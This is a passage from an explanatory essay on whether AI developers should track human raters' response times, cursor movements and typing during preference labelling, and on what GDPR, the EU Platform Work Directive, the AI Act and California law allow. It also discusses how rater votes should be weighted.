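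Technical problems can also make a rater look suspicious. *Do privacy assurances work* secretly tracked people's cursors as they answered health questions, but captured complete data for only 504 of 611 participants. The researchers attribute the losses to devices, browser settings, firewalls and poor connections. A rule that treated a missing trace as evasion would have flagged about one participant in six, and in paid work it would probably penalise people with older computers most.

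Cursor and typing records can also help identify people. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge this risk for cursor data and anonymised theirs before analysis. Typing is probably more revealing. Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021), in *TypeNet*, trained a model to decide whether two samples of typing came from the same person. Given five earlier samples and a new one of 50 keystrokes, or about ten words, it had an equal error rate of 2.2% on physical keyboards, meaning that it wrongly accepted other people 2.2% of the time and wrongly rejected the right person at the same rate.

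In a pool of 1,000 raters, that error rate would produce about 22 false matches, so a single short sample would narrow the search but not identify the rater. But a rater who writes explanations every day provides many samples, so removing the name from such a log doesn't reliably make it anonymous.

A worker who is flagged by mistake can lose access to later work as well as the fee for one task. A new worker with 57 approved tasks and 3 rejected ones has an approval rating of 95%. One more rejection lowers it to 93.4%, which would have shut the worker out of the study by de Langis and colleagues. If the client gives no reason for the rejection, the worker can't tell whether to read more slowly, change browsers or complain.

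Finally, a company may find new uses for data it collected to check quality. Researchers have built models to recognise Parkinson's disease from cursor traces, and patients with depression answered much more slowly than other people in one of the lie-detection studies. Neither result means that a company can diagnose anyone from an ordinary labelling log, but an employer could still act on a poor guess about a rater's health, and the rater might never learn of it.

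### Anonymous times or a profile of each rater?

A developer can attach a duration to each label and discard the rater's identity, or keep a profile of each rater's times and habits. An anonymous record might be "answer A, 42 seconds". Such records are enough to find pairs that take people unusually long, or to study how time relates to agreement across the dataset, but not to tell whether 42 seconds is slow for that rater.

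Profiles of individual raters give better statistics because raters differ so much. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, comparing response times within each rater improved the reward model, while comparing them across raters made it worse than ignoring time. *Do privacy assurances work* also standardised participants' times and movements against their own averages, because people use computers differently. The hierarchical model of speed and ability likewise needs many judgments from each person.

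A compromise is to use the profile briefly and keep only its result. The labelling platform could compare each response time with the rater's recent average, tag the label "fast", "typical" or "slow" for that rater, and delete the underlying times once the rater has been paid and can no longer appeal. The developer would receive the tag but not the rater's identity. This loses detail, but ResponseRank uses only the order of times anyway.

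The developer should also discard the exact time of day, because a label submitted at 14:03:27 can be matched with the platform's payment records. Keeping only the duration is safer, since 42 seconds would fit thousands of people. Full anonymity has a drawback for raters too, because nobody can correct or explain a record without knowing whose it is. That matters less if the developer never uses the record to make decisions about the rater.

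### Can people consent to tracking they don't know about?

The participants in *Do privacy assurances work* agreed to a consent form designed to hide the study's purpose, which was to detect lies. An ethics board had approved the form. The participants believed they were filling in a depression survey, and some saw a promise next to each health question not to share or sell their information.

The researchers can defend hiding a lie-detection test by arguing that people behave differently when they know about it, and an ethics board can weigh that argument against the deception. The argument is weaker for a developer, who would be tracking raters every working day and deciding whether to pay them. Raters can't object to a measure, or explain a slow answer, if they don't know the measure exists.

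The study also illustrates how hidden tracking can lead to doubtful conclusions. People shown both a privacy notice and a warning about inaccurate answers took longest, about 0.14 standard deviations longer than people shown neither. The researchers interpret the extra time as a sign of lying. But the notice and warning added one or more sentences to each question, so some of the extra time could be reading time. The participants' later corrections are better evidence of lying. The researchers asked them how far they had overstated or understated each answer, up to 5 points in either direction. Ignoring direction, the average was 0.84 points in the group shown both the notice and the warning and 0.47 in the group shown neither.

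The researchers suggest that clinicians should perhaps not ask patients to sign privacy policies just before collecting health information. Moving a notice to an earlier visit is compatible with consent because the patient still learns what will happen, but hiding the tracking from raters is not. Open tracking is also feasible. In the pilot survey by de Langis and colleagues, participants uncovered the text themselves and so knew that the cursor mattered. Eight of the 20 comments on this setup were positive and five were neutral.

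### What European law allows

The GDPR applies to any company that handles personal data through an establishment in the EU, wherever the raters live. It also applies to companies outside the EU that monitor people in the EU. Personal data means information about an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. A rater's labels, times and quality scores are probably personal data for the same reason, if someone can link them to the rater.

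A company must then tell raters what it collects and why, keep no more than it needs, and let them see their data. It also needs a legal basis for the monitoring. Consent is usually a weak one at work because people who depend on the income can't freely refuse. The company would more often rely on its "legitimate interests", which requires it to show that the monitoring is necessary and that raters' rights don't outweigh those interests. Timing answers to catch rapid guesses could pass that test. Keeping a record of every keystroke for years would be much harder to justify, and using the data to guess at raters' health would bring it under the stricter rules for health data.

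Replacing names with codes doesn't necessarily take data outside the GDPR. Under a 2025 reform draft, whether data counted as personal would depend on whether the company holding it could itself identify the person, so a developer who received response times for "rater 412" without the key to the codes might hold no personal data. The privacy campaign group noyb (2025) objected that the draft conflicts with existing case law because it ignores what later recipients could find out. Under a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), companies would still have to consider all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone.

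The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), is more specific. It covers platforms that organise paid work by individuals and monitor or manage them with software, which would include an online labelling marketplace. Its rules on monitoring protect self-employed people as well as employees. Among other things, they require a platform to:

- tell workers what it monitors, and the main factors in automated decisions and their relative importance
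- have a person, rather than software, decide to suspend or close an account
- give written reasons for refusing to pay, no later than the day the refusal takes effect
- answer a request to review a decision within two weeks.

These rules limit how much a platform can keep secret to make timing measures harder to game. It would have to disclose that response time affects pay and how much it matters, though perhaps not the exact cutoff. The rights to reasons and review exclude "business users". EU law defines these as people who sell to consumers through online platforms, so the exclusion probably doesn't affect someone who labels data for an AI company.

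The directive also bans platforms from using monitoring software to process data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state", or to infer disability or state of health. It doesn't define psychological state. A response time of 42 seconds doesn't describe one by itself, but an estimate that a named rater was unsure or inattentive may well do so. If so, the directive would bar platforms from drawing many of the inferences that researchers hope to make from process traces when those inferences are about identifiable people. An estimate of how strongly people in general prefer one answer wouldn't raise this problem.

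Most EU countries have not yet turned these rules into national law. All but four missed the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, name Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About half of the other countries were debating bills just before the deadline. A month before it, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) reported in *Employees without Employers* that the upper house of Germany's parliament was still calling on the government to present a bill. Raters generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed its own law.

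Even then, the directive will apply only to work performed in the EU. A rater in Nairobi who works for a French platform can rely on the GDPR, but not on the directive's right to written reasons when a platform doesn't pay for work.

### Keystrokes and emotions

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to online workplaces and recruitment, but only to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics. The guidelines don't count preventing fraud as a safety reason. They do treat typing style as biometric data, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25*. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act doesn't require biometric data to identify anyone.

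The guidelines are non-binding, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes, so courts could disagree with them. The table applies the two laws to some possible uses of rater data.

| Use of the data | AI Act's ban on inferring emotions | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging answers given in under 5 seconds | Doesn't apply | Allows it if the platform tells raters |
| Inferring frustration from typing rhythm | Applies | Prohibits it |
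| Inferring frustration from the words of an explanation | Doesn't apply | Prohibits it |
| Inferring tiredness from slower answers | Doesn't apply, because fatigue is a physical state | Unclear; may count as health or psychological state |
| Searching all accounts for a banned rater's typing rhythm | Doesn't apply | Prohibits it |

The last row concerns comparing one person with everyone in a database. The Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* distinguishes this from checking a person against their own stored sample, which the directive's wording doesn't seem to prohibit.

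Lie detection is harder to classify, because an intention to deceive isn't an emotion. Freshfields reads the guidelines as extending the ban to intentions, while the Future of Privacy Forum considers this unclear. It is also uncertain whether confidence counts as an emotion. It isn't among the AI Act's examples, which include satisfaction and embarrassment, but the list isn't exhaustive.

### California's approach

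American rules differ from state to state. Biometric Update's *Emotion AI excites some businesses but the legal landscape feels fickle* describes a "raft of diverse U.S. state data privacy laws" that may cover emotional and behavioural data. California's Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees and independent contractors since 2023. Larger companies must tell workers in the state what data they collect and why, and workers can ask to see the data or have it corrected or deleted, with exceptions. The Act counts keystroke patterns as biometric information if they contain identifying information.

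California regulates the use of such data more than it forbids particular inferences, and the Act contains no general ban on inferring emotions at work. Under regulations approved in 2025, companies must give notice from January 1, 2027 if software replaces, or largely replaces, human judgment in decisions on matters such as hiring and pay. A labelling company that operates worldwide may therefore owe different explanations to two raters in different places who failed the same time check on the same task.

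### Should some raters count for more?

It could still be unfair to use a lawful and accurate measure to give one rater's view more weight than another's. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answer to such design questions depends on the role of raters. They may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, provide evidence, or have authority to decide how a system should behave.

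If raters stand in for the developer, the developer can weight them by how well they match its own views. OpenAI's researchers did this with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they generally turned away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater with a low weight may deserve better pay or clearer instructions, but isn't entitled to a say in the result.

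If raters provide evidence about a fact, weighting by reliability is natural. For independent raters and two equally likely answers, the best weight for someone who is right with probability $p$ is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the best rater always outvotes the others and the group is right 90% of the time. With equal votes, it would be right only 79% of the time. Response time should affect a rater's weight only if it improves the estimate of $p$, the rater's probability of being right. Whether it does depends on the task.

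Evidence about what a community thinks is different, because the developer wants to measure the raters' own views. Suppose 32 of 40 second-language readers prefer the plainer of two answers, as do 23 of 60 first-language readers. The plainer answer wins by 55 to 45. If the developer halves the weight of the second-language readers because they answer slowly, the plainer answer loses by 41 to 39. The second-language readers weren't mistaken about their own preferences, so the weighting has made the estimate worse.

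If raters have authority, the same calculation takes away part of their vote. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature", whose right to decide comes from being a random or representative sample of the public. On this view, gold labels and agreement between raters are the wrong tests, because members of a legislature may legitimately disagree. Unequal weights aren't always wrong, and Coyne allows that a developer might, for example, give extra weight to a minority group. But people can debate that choice openly, and reading faster doesn't give a rater a better claim to influence.

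Defenders of time-based weights can reasonably reply that they want to count how much people care, so that a weak majority preference doesn't always defeat a strong minority one. But under the weights Echenique and colleagues propose, one very fast click can count 25 times as much as a considered answer. A developer could instead give every rater the same total weight and use time only to divide it among that rater's own judgments. Each rater would then have equal influence overall, with more of it on the questions they seem to care about. This requires linking each rater's judgments, at least until the weights are calculated, which gives raters somewhat less privacy.

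Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into parts and choosing the right model for each. For example, a developer could weight raters by accuracy when they check an answer's facts and equally when they say which tone they prefer. Coyne also warns against presenting a system as reflecting the judgment of the public or experts when the developer kept control, which can make the developer seem less responsible for harm than it is. A company could be accused of this if it said "the public chose this" after secretly using response times to decide whose choices counted.

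Discarding an answer given too quickly for anyone to have read the material is easier to defend than giving slow readers' answers less weight. Discarding such an answer is like rejecting a spoiled ballot, provided that the minimum time allows for screen readers and other ways of working, and that raters know about the rule and can appeal.
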